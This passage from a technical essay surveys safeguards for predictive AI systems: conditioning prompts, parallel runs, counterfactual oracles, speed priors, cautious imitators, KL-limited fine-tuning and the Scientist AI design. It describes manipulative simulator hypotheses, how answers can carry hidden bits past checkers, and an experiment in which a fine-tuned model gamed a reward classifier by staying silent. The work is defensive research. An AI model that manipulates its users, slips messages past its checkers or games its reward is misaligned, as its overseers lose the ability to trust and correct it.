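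Suppose each part needs an independent condition with a 10 percent probability, and the safe floor is 0.1 percent. Separate prompts stay well above the floor, but if each prompt included all the earlier conditions, their combined probability would reach it at the third step. This accumulation rules out most methods that build a long argument from short runs. The predictor may also eventually infer that a predictor like itself wrote the earlier research, and such a predictor is not guaranteed to be safe.

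Parallel runs also give manipulation more chances. If each run has a 1 percent risk of imitating a manipulative agent, and the runs are independent, the risk over $n$ runs is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 63 percent for 100 runs. Hubinger and colleagues see a way out if the runs are correlated. The user may be unsure whether manipulative AIs are likely, while the predictor is practically certain one way or the other. Either all similar prompts then lead to an AI author or none do, and extra runs add nothing to the user's risk.

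| Number of runs | Risk if each run is independent | Risk if all runs share one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

This safeguard fails for the ideal predictor. Sampling a continuation from $M$ is equivalent to drawing one program from the posterior and copying its output. Each run starts again from the prompt and draws a new program, so if manipulative hypotheses hold 1 percent of the posterior, every run carries a new 1 percent risk. Making the prompts more alike doesn't change this, because the uncertainty is in the predictor itself. Shorter runs also don't protect against simulators, who don't have to wait for anyone to invent AI in our world. Splitting one long prediction into 100 short ones can therefore raise the chance that manipulative output reaches the user from 1 percent to 63 percent.

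The same independence helps if the user compares several answers to one question. With three runs per question and a majority vote, manipulation succeeds only if at least two of the runs go wrong. If each run has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, this happens for about 3 in 10,000 questions, so the chance of it happening at least once in 100 questions is about 3 percent. Hubinger and colleagues mention voting but warn that it assumes a single bad answer can't do harm by itself, for instance by attacking the computer that counts the votes. Voting also requires answers that can match, and it makes manipulation more likely if manipulative hypotheses have more than half of the posterior.

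If a mixed network closely approximates its training mixture, the same arithmetic applies to any uncertainty about the author under that mixture. A network trained only on random programs would also make a new draw each time, but it would have no human researchers to predict, so there would be no research to divide.

### Asking for advice

Users could also ask the predictor how to condition it. People seem more likely to make progress on prompting predictors than to solve AI alignment as a whole, so a prompt about the narrower topic conditions on a less improbable event. For example, if the chance of finding a useful text on prompting is 1 percent and the chance of finding a full alignment solution is 0.01 percent, a 0.1 percent prior probability of a manipulative AI rises to 9 percent when the prompt asks for the text on prompting and to 91 percent when it asks for the full solution.

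The user still needs a reason to trust the first answer. Hubinger and colleagues add that the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists, and by then a careful laboratory would have used up its lead building the predictor. They recommend working on the problem beforehand, partly because the predicted researchers are more likely to succeed if real people have made more progress.

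If a user asks the ideal predictor for advice on prompting, simulators have an especially strong incentive to manipulate the answer, because it influences all later prompts. The user would have to find a way to trust the predictor's output before asking. A mixed network raises the same problem to the extent that its answer depends on programs containing agents. A network trained only on random programs can't interpret the request.

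### Asking for less

A request that ordinary people could plausibly fulfil needs no improbable explanation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend never asking for more than the predictor can deliver. They suggest trying increasingly improbable prompts, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping when it no longer improves. Suppose prompts with probabilities of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent produce answers that score 60, 75 and 75. If the prior probability of an AI author is 0.1 percent, moving from the second prompt to the third raises the risk of an AI author from about 9 to 50 percent without improving the answer.

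Hubinger and colleagues hope to use conditioning to extract, at most, roughly what a highly capable group of people could accomplish under perfect conditions in about five years. Conditioning on work beyond the ability of any human society would practically guarantee an AI author. They hope that work below this limit would be enough to help make the next generation of AI safe.

The advice applies whatever prior a predictor puts on its hypotheses, because a more probable prompt leaves a manipulative hypothesis with more competition. For trained networks, low training loss is also better evidence of an accurate answer when the prompt comes from a common family. This holds even for a network trained only on random programs, although the common prompts in its training data are simple patterns of symbols instead of everyday requests.

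However, modest prompts do not protect against simulators who already have most of the predictor's weight before the user types anything. For example, asking a universal predictor whether to launch a weapon could be dangerous even if the answer is a single word that any person could have written.

### Checking or limiting the answer

The remaining way to deal with an untrusted author is to accept only answers that don't require trust. If a program checks every step of a formal proof, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, an AI or a simulator wrote it. But in 2023 Hubinger and colleagues thought this approach was unlikely to be effective. They wrote that they knew how to formally verify almost none of the outputs people might want from a powerful AI, and they expected any checker to have weaknesses, particularly if people read what it accepts.

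A valid proof can still carry a message, since choosing one of 1,024 acceptable proofs of a theorem conveys 10 bits. It is safest for people to see only whether the proof checker accepted a proof, and to treat the checker as a possible target of attack.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, extend the idea of restricting answers beyond mathematics. They define an oracle as an AI that only answers questions. Their low-bandwidth oracle chooses from answers that people have judged safe in advance, such as "yes" and "no". Answers that are safe individually may still be dangerous in combination. If people trust messages of up to 5 bits and ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the oracles can jointly choose from 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question.

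Since even a short answer can be self-fulfilling, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same when people hear it.

Proof checking and short answers can be used with all three predictors, because neither depends on assumptions about the prior. They limit the harm from a manipulative answer but don't make one less likely. With the ideal predictor, one manipulative program could choose a series of yes-or-no answers within a single run, so 100 answers would give it 100 bits of influence. A network trained only on random programs might rarely produce a valid proof, but the checker would reject invalid ones.

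### Forecasts that nobody reads

Of the previous methods, only predicting the past is aimed directly at self-fulfilling forecasts. To prevent these forecasts, a user can ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle builds this question into training.

The oracle first gives its answer $o$ about some future quantity $F$, such as a company's profit. A random device then decides what happens to the answer. Usually, the system ends the episode with no reward and people read the answer afterwards. With a small probability, an erasure event $E$ occurs. The system then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

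$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule and $I_E$ is 1 if erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The oracle gets the best expected reward by answering

$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$$

which is the average outcome if nobody reads the answer. This number can't depend on the answer, so there is only one best forecast, even if several forecasts would be fixed points when published. In the bank example, depositors who see no forecast stay calm, so the oracle forecasts a run with a probability of 5 percent.

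*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one real and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

A counterfactual oracle's answer may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw the forecast for a company, its profit became 70 percent of the original figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts went unread, but not when people read them. The only forecast for that company that would have been accurate after publication was 10.5, which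 the oracle is designed not to look for.

This kind of error is desirable in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. It proposes a variant in which erasure happens only in the oracle's internal planning model, so nobody has to discard real answers.

Erasure also limits which questions the oracle can learn to answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn this only if people test the treatment in the cases where they never see the oracle's answer.

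### Erasure in training and erasure in a prompt

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains why the random choice matters. The system waits until the oracle has answered before deciding whether the episode will count for training. If the oracle can't predict this choice, training episodes are a random sample of all episodes, so an oracle that behaves well in training should also behave well in use. Training on old data doesn't provide this assurance. The drawback is that training requires many questions. If the system erases 1 percent of the answers for training, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions.

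The guarantee also fails if information leaks from an erased answer. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people still want to know the answer after an erasure and may ask again in different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn against asking a second oracle, because the first would then predict what happens after people read the second one's answer. Even if nobody repeats a question, two companies' counterfactual oracles can jointly produce a self-fulfilling forecast, because each predicts what happens when people read the other's answer.

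A user can instead describe the erasure in a prompt, for example by reporting that everybody ignored the predictor's output. Hubinger and colleagues object that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so this report might suggest that a manipulative AI has taken over. They prefer to actually commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then to state in the prompt that it did.

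Suppose the number comes up once in 1,000 draws. If no AI can influence the generator or fake its result, seeing the number does not change the probability that a manipulative AI exists. If such an AI can fake the result, seeing the number raises that probability from a prior of 0.1 percent to 50 percent. Committing to ignore half of all forecasts would raise the 0.1 percent only to about 0.2 percent, but people would lose the use of those forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues remain generally pessimistic because a prompt can establish only that the generator seemed random. They are somewhat more hopeful about describing a world without any powerful AI, which would also rule out other predictors.

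But Rubi and Johannes note that people in a world without oracles would have good reason to build one. They suggest imagining a simple replacement that always publishes fixed probabilities. The predictor's answer then depends on which probabilities are chosen. In the bank example, a replacement forecast of 10 percent keeps depositors calm, so the predictor answers 5 percent. A replacement forecast of 50 percent causes a panic, so the predictor answers 99 percent, and publishing that answer causes a real run.

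The ideal predictor isn't trained on rewards, but a user can get a similar effect by recording outcomes only when nobody read the forecast. Manipulative hypotheses then can't gain weight by causing the events they predict. When forecasts go unread, the bank stays safe 95 percent of the time, which rules out hypotheses that were certain of a run.

At the same time, false forecasts become harder to detect. In the earlier example, the simulators' limit of ten errors counts only errors that enter the record. If 1 percent of forecasts go unread, an average of about 990 false forecasts can reach the public before ten unread ones enter the record. *Counterfactual Oracles* also lists simulators among the problems that erasure leaves unsolved, because simulators could alter the outcomes the oracle learns from.

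When a network is trained only on random programs, in a sense nobody reads its training forecasts, but the training episodes are not a random sample of the questions people later ask about our world. Developers of a mixed network could add such a sample through continued training with erasure. If a prompt only describes an erasure, whether the description has the intended effect depends on how the network generalises.

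### The safeguards compared

In the table, P marks a verdict that follows from a published argument about predictors of this kind, and I marks a verdict inferred from how the predictor works. In the ideal predictor column, P refers to the arguments about simulators in Hubinger and colleagues and in *Counterfactual Oracles*.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Ideal predictor | Random programs only | Mixture |
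|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a world with little AI | Knowledge of our world; a fairly probable condition | Helps against AIs here (I), not simulators (P) | Fails (I) | Helps if the prompt resembles real text (I) |
| Describe safe AI | Knowledge of which methods are safe | Helps against AIs here (I), not simulators (P) | Fails (I) | Useful as a backup (I) |
| Predict the past | Dated data about our world | Helps against AIs here (I), not simulators (P) | Fails (I) | Works best if all real text predates the cutoff (I) |
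| Split into parallel runs | Independent parts; correlated risk | Increases the total risk (I) | No research to divide (I) | Risk grows if the network is unsure of the author (I) |
| Ask how to condition | A trustworthy first answer | Fails against simulators (I) | Fails (I) | Helps only if the first answer is safe (I) |
| Ask for less | Probable prompts | Helps (I), but not if simulators dominate from the start (P) | Helps with accuracy (I) | Helps (I) |
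| Accept only checked proofs | A sound checker; little exposure to the text | Works for formal tasks (I) | Safe but rarely useful (I) | Works for formal tasks (I) |
| Unread forecasts, in training | Random erasure; no leaks | Helps against self-fulfilling forecasts (I), not simulators (P) | No sample of real questions (I) | Helps with continued training on real questions (I) |
| Unread forecasts, in a prompt | A believable report of erasure | Fails against simulators (P) | Fails (I) | Weak (I) |

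## Safeguards that change the prior, the data or the learner

A prompt can't rule out simulators, because they can copy anything a user writes. Developers have more control before anyone writes a prompt, when they choose the reference machine, the training data and the training method. They can use these choices to reduce the weight of manipulative hypotheses or to limit the influence that weight gives them.

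### Tying the predictor to one camera

If a predictor models its camera as one particular physical process, nothing leads it to forecast what a simulated copy of that process would record. Hubinger and colleagues include this kind of camera in their definition of the model they want. Developers could encourage a model to learn such a camera by labeling training documents with their dates and web addresses and committing, as visibly as possible, to never using a false label in training. Users could still put false labels in prompts, provided the model has learned a camera that points only at the training data. A model that predicts any data stream resembling its training data might treat those prompts as part of the stream, and the false labels would then affect what it infers about the world.

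The definition of $M$ doesn't specify a camera, so the ideal predictor can't have a fixed one. A designer could choose a reference machine on which the intended data source has a very short description, but would first need to write a program for our world and the recording device in it.

Real training data can stand in for that program. In the earlier calculation of the safe floor, the intended process had weight $2^{-500}$ and the manipulative agents had weight $2^{-530}$, a disadvantage of 30 bits. If 99 percent of a network's training sequences are real text and 1 percent are outputs of random programs, the source of the real text has weight 0.99 however complicated it is, while the agents' weight drops to $2^{-530}/100$. Their disadvantage grows to about 537 bits, so they dominate only after a prompt that they are about $2^{537}$ times more likely to produce than the real source is.

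This addresses the fault Wyeth found in the universal prior, under which the intended program must use bits to specify that its data come from a predictor's sensors. It doesn't address AI authors in our own world, because they write some of the real text. The calculation also describes the exact mixture, not the network. A physical camera and a simulated one that has shown the same data lead to the same forecasts so far, so we can't tell from a low training loss which of them a network has learned.

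### Filtering out what agents write

Developers could also remove AI-written documents from the training data. The model would then train on many documents about AIs but never have to predict an AI's output, and it might learn that its camera doesn't record AI text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if any AI text gets through, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the training data, and that even with a perfect filter, nobody knows how to control which rule the model learns. They consider the most serious problem to be that a manipulative AI could persuade people to write what it wants, and the filter would accept their text as human.

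For random programs, the equivalent would be to remove the output of every program that contains an agent. No algorithm can do this for all programs. For any program $p$, one can build another that runs $p$ and, if $p$ stops, lets an agent write the output. A filter that always recognised agents' output could therefore be used to decide whether $p$ stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

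A step limit removes the undecidability, because a computer can run each program to the end and record everything it does. But the filter still needs a definition of an agent that it can apply to the changing contents of a program's memory, and none is available. The output alone is even less informative, because agents who copy a sequence correctly print the same symbols as an honest program until they deviate, and a training sequence may end before that.

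An imperfect filter could still help. If it removed 99.9 percent of the weight of manipulative programs and left honest ones alone, the manipulative programs would incur a penalty of about 10 bits. That would cancel their advantage in the earlier example, where the intended program is 350 bits long and the program with agents is 340. A safer but more drastic option is to use a language too weak to express an agent. In a variable-order Markov source, for example, the next symbol depends only on the last few symbols, so the source can't plan. But a predictor trained only on such sources could not learn many simple patterns and would no longer be universal.

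### Charging programs for time

Simulated civilisations benefit from the fact that running time is free in the universal prior. A speed prior removes this advantage by giving slow programs less weight. Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2002, and Filan, Leike and Hutter studied it further in 2016. Grau-Moya and colleagues list the speed prior among the approximations to Solomonoff's ideal. A simple version divides each program's weight by $t(p,x)$, the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$:

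$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Doubling the running time therefore has the same effect as adding one bit to the program. In the example above, the agents' program was 10 bits shorter than the intended one. If it is also slower, it loses this lead:

| Steps in the agents' program, relative to the intended one | Odds under the speed prior |
|---|---|
| The same number | About 1,000 to 1 for the agents |
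| A thousand times as many | About even |
| A million times as many | About 1,000 to 1 for the intended program |
| A billion times as many | About a million to 1 for the intended program |

The program containing the agents is slower than the intended program if its civilisation copies our data by simulating our universe from the beginning, because it does all the work of the intended program and also needs time to produce the civilisation. It need not be slower if the civilisation finds a shortcut that predicts our data without a full simulation. An honest program could use the same shortcut, but the shortcut would have to be written into it, making it longer. The civilisation discovers the shortcut while its program runs, which adds running time but no length.

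Suppose a full simulation of our universe takes $10^{120}$ steps, while a civilisation can arise and find a good shortcut within $10^{60}$ steps. The time penalty is then about 399 bits for the intended program and 199 bits for the program with agents, whose lead grows from 10 bits to about 210. A speed prior can therefore make manipulation more likely, but whether it does depends on running times that nobody knows.

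The penalty has little effect on accuracy when the source is a deterministic program. Each wrong bet on the next bit still at least halves the remaining weight, and the true program's weight is $2^{-\ell(p)}/t$ after $t$ steps, so the predictor makes at most

$$\ell(p) + \log_2 t$$

errors in that time. For a 350-bit program that runs for $10^{15}$ steps, the limit is about 400 errors instead of 350.

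A hard step limit, like the one in the BrainPhoque experiment, excludes both slow civilisations and honest simulations of our universe. Developers could get the gentler penalty of a speed prior by drawing a new random limit for each sampled program, with probability $1/t$ that the limit is at least $t$ steps. A program that needs 1,000 steps would then finish, on average, once in every 1,000 times it was sampled. In practice the computing budget would still impose a maximum, so a program that needs $10^{60}$ steps would never finish.

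### Lowering the weight of chosen programs

Under Theorem 9 of *Learning Universal Predictors*, developers have wide freedom to choose the probability $Q(q)$ of each program $q$ without losing universality, but every finite program must keep a positive probability. They therefore can't eliminate manipulative programs, though they can make a given program's probability as small as they like, for instance by dividing it by $2^{1000}$.

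But the same agents can appear in many programs. A program can start with an interpreter for another language and then contain the agents' world written in that language. Xu's python^10 example used `exec` in this way. If $Q$ doesn't penalise the disguised program, the agents lose at most about the length of the interpreter, say 60 bits, however heavily $Q$ penalises the undisguised version.

More generally, the new prior is the ordinary universal prior of another machine $V$. Since $V$ is universal, it can run the old machine's programs with a translator of some fixed length $c$, so the change of prior can't penalise any hypothesis by more than about $c$ bits. To penalise the agents more heavily, a designer has to choose a $Q$ that makes the translator longer, but this also lengthens the programs of honest hypotheses unless they have short descriptions on $V$.

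In the example, a loss of 60 bits would turn the agents' 10-bit lead into a 50-bit lead for the intended program, provided $Q$ didn't penalize that program too. But the two programs are hard to tell apart. Both may consist of simple physical laws, a simple starting state and a rule for reading the output, so a penalty on short programs that simulate rich worlds would affect both. They differ in whether anyone in the simulated world chooses the output, and a filter can't reliably detect that.

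Wrongly penalising an honest source does more harm to a trained network than to the ideal predictor, because the term for imperfect training in Li and Teng's bound doubles with each bit of penalty. Grau-Moya and colleagues' reweighting was meant to make outputs more interesting rather than safer. If programs that contain agents also tend to produce interesting outputs, this kind of sampler would increase their weight.

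### Asking a person when the hypotheses disagree

Instead of changing the weights, a predictor can be designed not to rely on a hypothesis when another plausible one makes a different prediction. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops this idea for an imitator, a program that learns to act like a particular person, called the demonstrator. The imitator starts with a set of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each.

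At every step, the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps the model in position $n$ if

$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses. A model therefore stays if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act and updates its weights on the answer.

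Suppose three models have posterior weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The imitator drops only the third model, because 10 percent is less than a fifth of the total. The first model gives actions A and B probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, while the second gives each 50 percent. The imitator does A with probability 50 percent, does B with probability 10 percent, and asks with probability 40 percent.

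This rule would take away most of the simulators' power if it were applied to prediction. Suppose manipulative hypotheses hold 99.9 percent of the posterior and the intended one holds 0.1 percent. An ordinary Bayesian predictor almost always follows the simulators. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-5}$, the cautious predictor keeps both kinds of hypothesis. When the simulators print a false symbol and the intended program prints the true one, each symbol has zero probability under one of the two, so the predictor has to ask for the true symbol. Simulators can use up a question this way, but they can't determine the answer, which eliminates the programs that printed the false symbol.

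Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays among the kept ones with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. If we count from the moment when the intended program holds 0.1 percent, the chance that the predictor ever drops it is at most about 1 percent. The questions also become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, then

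$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \theta_t^3 \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The right side is finite but can be very large. With two possible symbols and the numbers above, it is about $5 \times 10^{19}$. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on $\alpha$ and $w$ disappointing and don't know whether a better bound exists.

The method did much better than the bound in a toy example. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. If all the models started with equal weight, the bound for this case would be about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to be informative for a run of 32,768 steps.

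Another theorem shows that events the demonstrator would almost never cause, such as disasters, also remain unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true model stays among the kept ones. The bound is again very loose. With two actions, a true model of weight 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.01, the demonstrator's probability of causing the event must be below about $10^{-346}$ before the bound falls below one, even for a single step. The theorems also assume that the true model is among the hypotheses, which is a mild assumption for a universal prior, but the designer still has to estimate the true model's weight to choose $\alpha$.

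A larger problem arises when the user makes up the prompt. A predictor following a weather station can get the true value by waiting for the next reading. But when the prompt is the abstract of a proof that nobody has found, there is no real continuation to look up, so the predictor can only decline to answer. This is better than giving a manipulative answer, but it provides no evidence against the manipulative hypotheses, so the same disagreement will come up next time.

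Honest hypotheses will also give different predictions for how such a paper continues, so the predictor might produce no answer to most of the requests that make conditioning attractive. The user asked the predictor because no mathematician had managed to write the proof, so having a mathematician write the next line instead is unlikely to help.

### Fine-tuning close to an imitator

Developers who fine-tune a predictor of human text with RLHF usually add a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for differing from the original model. The penalty is large if the fine-tuned model often does something to which the original assigned very low probability, so it seems to keep the model close to human behaviour.

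*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. The original model only imitates people, so a fine-tuned model can stay close to it without staying close to them. Suppose a person would never delete a certain file, but the original model is unsure and gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. A fine-tuned model that deletes the file with the same probability has zero divergence from the original model but infinite divergence from the person.

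Their main theorem concerns an imitator with a universal prior. Any hypothesis about the person has a changed version that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The change adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, mostly to describe the reward and the event. No amount of data from before the event changes the odds between the two versions, so until then the imitator gives the changed version at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

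If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, an imitator on its own would follow a changed version in about one in a billion cases, but a fine-tuned model that is allowed a total divergence of about 30 bits can follow it every time. The changed versions resemble the manipulative hypotheses in Christiano's argument, but they need only an instruction to switch, not a simulated civilisation. Reward-based fine-tuning searches for the ones that earn the most reward.

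More training data can help by making new events more complicated to describe, which increases $\Delta$, but this effect is very slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. An agent that waits long enough will therefore meet a simple situation that never came up in the data. The theorem matters for safety if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward.

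The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. A fine-tuned version played a teacher, and the original played the student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model over a 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

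With the larger limit, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, for half of the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, the original model assigned high probability to more silence, so further silent turns added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the teacher was silent at least as often.

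GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred those that involved less fine-tuning:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

A limit of 10 nats lets a model consistently do what the original would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an imitator gives too much probability to simple behaviour and that fine-tuning exploits this. It didn't test whether a model waits for an unprecedented event, and the researchers note that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. They add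 that silence is simple in its own right, whereas the theorem is about behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward.

The 2024 paper proposes measuring the divergence from the cautious imitator of the previous section instead. As long as that imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A fine-tuned model that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the person, and it cannot do anything the person would never do.

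Nobody knows how to build this imitator at scale. Several ordinary models could stand in for the set of kept hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The fine-tuned model would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and staying close to human behaviour would limit how far it could exceed human ability.

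### Training without regard to consequences

Another approach is to make sure that a predictor never chooses a forecast because of its effects, a property that Rubi Hudson and co-workers call consequence-blindness in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Hubinger and colleagues find this property hard to define, because a forecast can affect its own accuracy in many ways. Readers may react to the forecast, other AIs may try to predict it, and people may ask different questions afterwards. Developers might try to train a model to ignore these effects in its reasoning, but Hubinger and colleagues think that controlling how a model reasons about its own predictions would be extremely difficult.

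The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-workers instead apply the restriction to the training process. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Its training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world, and one option is to allow only counterfactual questions. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

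In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a formal argument. Their training process is consequence-invariant, meaning it depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior. Developers may not reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, or use those outcomes to choose between versions of it. They can later record the outcomes and include them as ordinary data in a new training run.

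The design also records most documents in the dataset as claims made by particular authors, and treats whether each claim is true as a separate, hidden variable. A user can then ask how likely a proof is to be valid, instead of asking how a document that claims to contain a proof would continue. This is meant to let the predictor learn about people's goals without imitating them. It would also help with the problem that a prompt can only describe observations, if the predictor learns to answer factual questions correctly in areas where the data contain mostly claims.

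Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much the answer would increase the risk of harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. When several different forecasts would each prove accurate if released, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, such a rule could select the 5 percent forecast over the 99 percent one.

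The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof groups possible predictors by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase this fraction. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training increases the fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

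Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way over many questions. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, and consequence-invariant training doesn't directly reward it. But the theorem doesn't give either number's value, and dangerous predictors could still share some feature that training happens to favour.

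The universal predictor $M$ already has this protection, since its forecasts depend only on the reference machine and the data, not on the forecasts' consequences. It can still give most of its weight to programs that contain manipulative agents. Bengio and colleagues define their honest target as the correct posterior for the chosen prior and dataset, and their argument requires this target to be safe when used with the guardrail. If simulators dominated the posterior, a perfectly trained predictor would repeat their forecasts. The guardrail would rely on the same posterior, so the simulators could make a harmful answer look safe.

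Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen prior or dataset could make the target harmful, and they require both to be neutral. Their guarantee does not cover misuse, hostile prompts or interactions between several predictors. They specify what converting documents should achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

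Training on random programs is consequence-invariant if the program distribution is fixed in advance. Converting documents helps little there because the outputs have no authors. The design treats executed computations as facts, so developers could record that a particular program printed a particular string. But a predictor that sees the program learns to run code, whereas one trained only on outputs learns to infer the hidden program.

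### Looking inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues hope that pretraining will usually produce a genuine predictor, even if developers have no tools for examining the network's internals. To address anthropic capture, however, developers would have to check how the network represents its camera.

Interpretability is easiest to test where researchers can calculate the correct answer, as in the coin-flip experiments of Mikulik and co-workers. Nobody can calculate the posterior for a large language model, so researchers have no comparable answer to check its internal states against. Testing the model's behaviour can't replace this check, because two networks can make the same forecasts for different reasons.

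A network with a general method of searching for explanations might generate a simulation hypothesis only after an unusual prompt, so researchers would have to examine the network while it processes such prompts. Finding no trace of the hypothesis while the network processes ordinary text would be weak evidence that it never generates one.

Bengio and colleagues propose making some of the hypotheses readable by design. A component called the Explainer generates statements that might account for the data, and the predictor estimates the probability of each one and uses these estimates in the final forecast. If a forecast depended on the statement "these observations come from a simulation", the statement could appear in the explanation, where people could object to it. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another, which makes it harder to attach a harmless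 explanation to a forecast made for other reasons.

They accept that a network might hold beliefs that it can't express in such statements, so an explanation with no reference to simulators would not prove that simulators had no influence. Access to every hypothesis would not be enough either. The ideal predictor's hypotheses are programs that anyone could in principle print out, but a 340-bit program for a simple world contains no mention of the civilisation that will arise in it.

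Random-program data would allow a more direct test of interpretability methods. Researchers could add programs that copy another program's output until a rare pattern appears, then switch to different output. They would know how often these programs occur in training, so they could calculate the correct odds of a switch at every point. They could then check whether a method recovers those odds from the network's internal states before the pattern appears, when the network's next-symbol forecasts don't yet reveal them.
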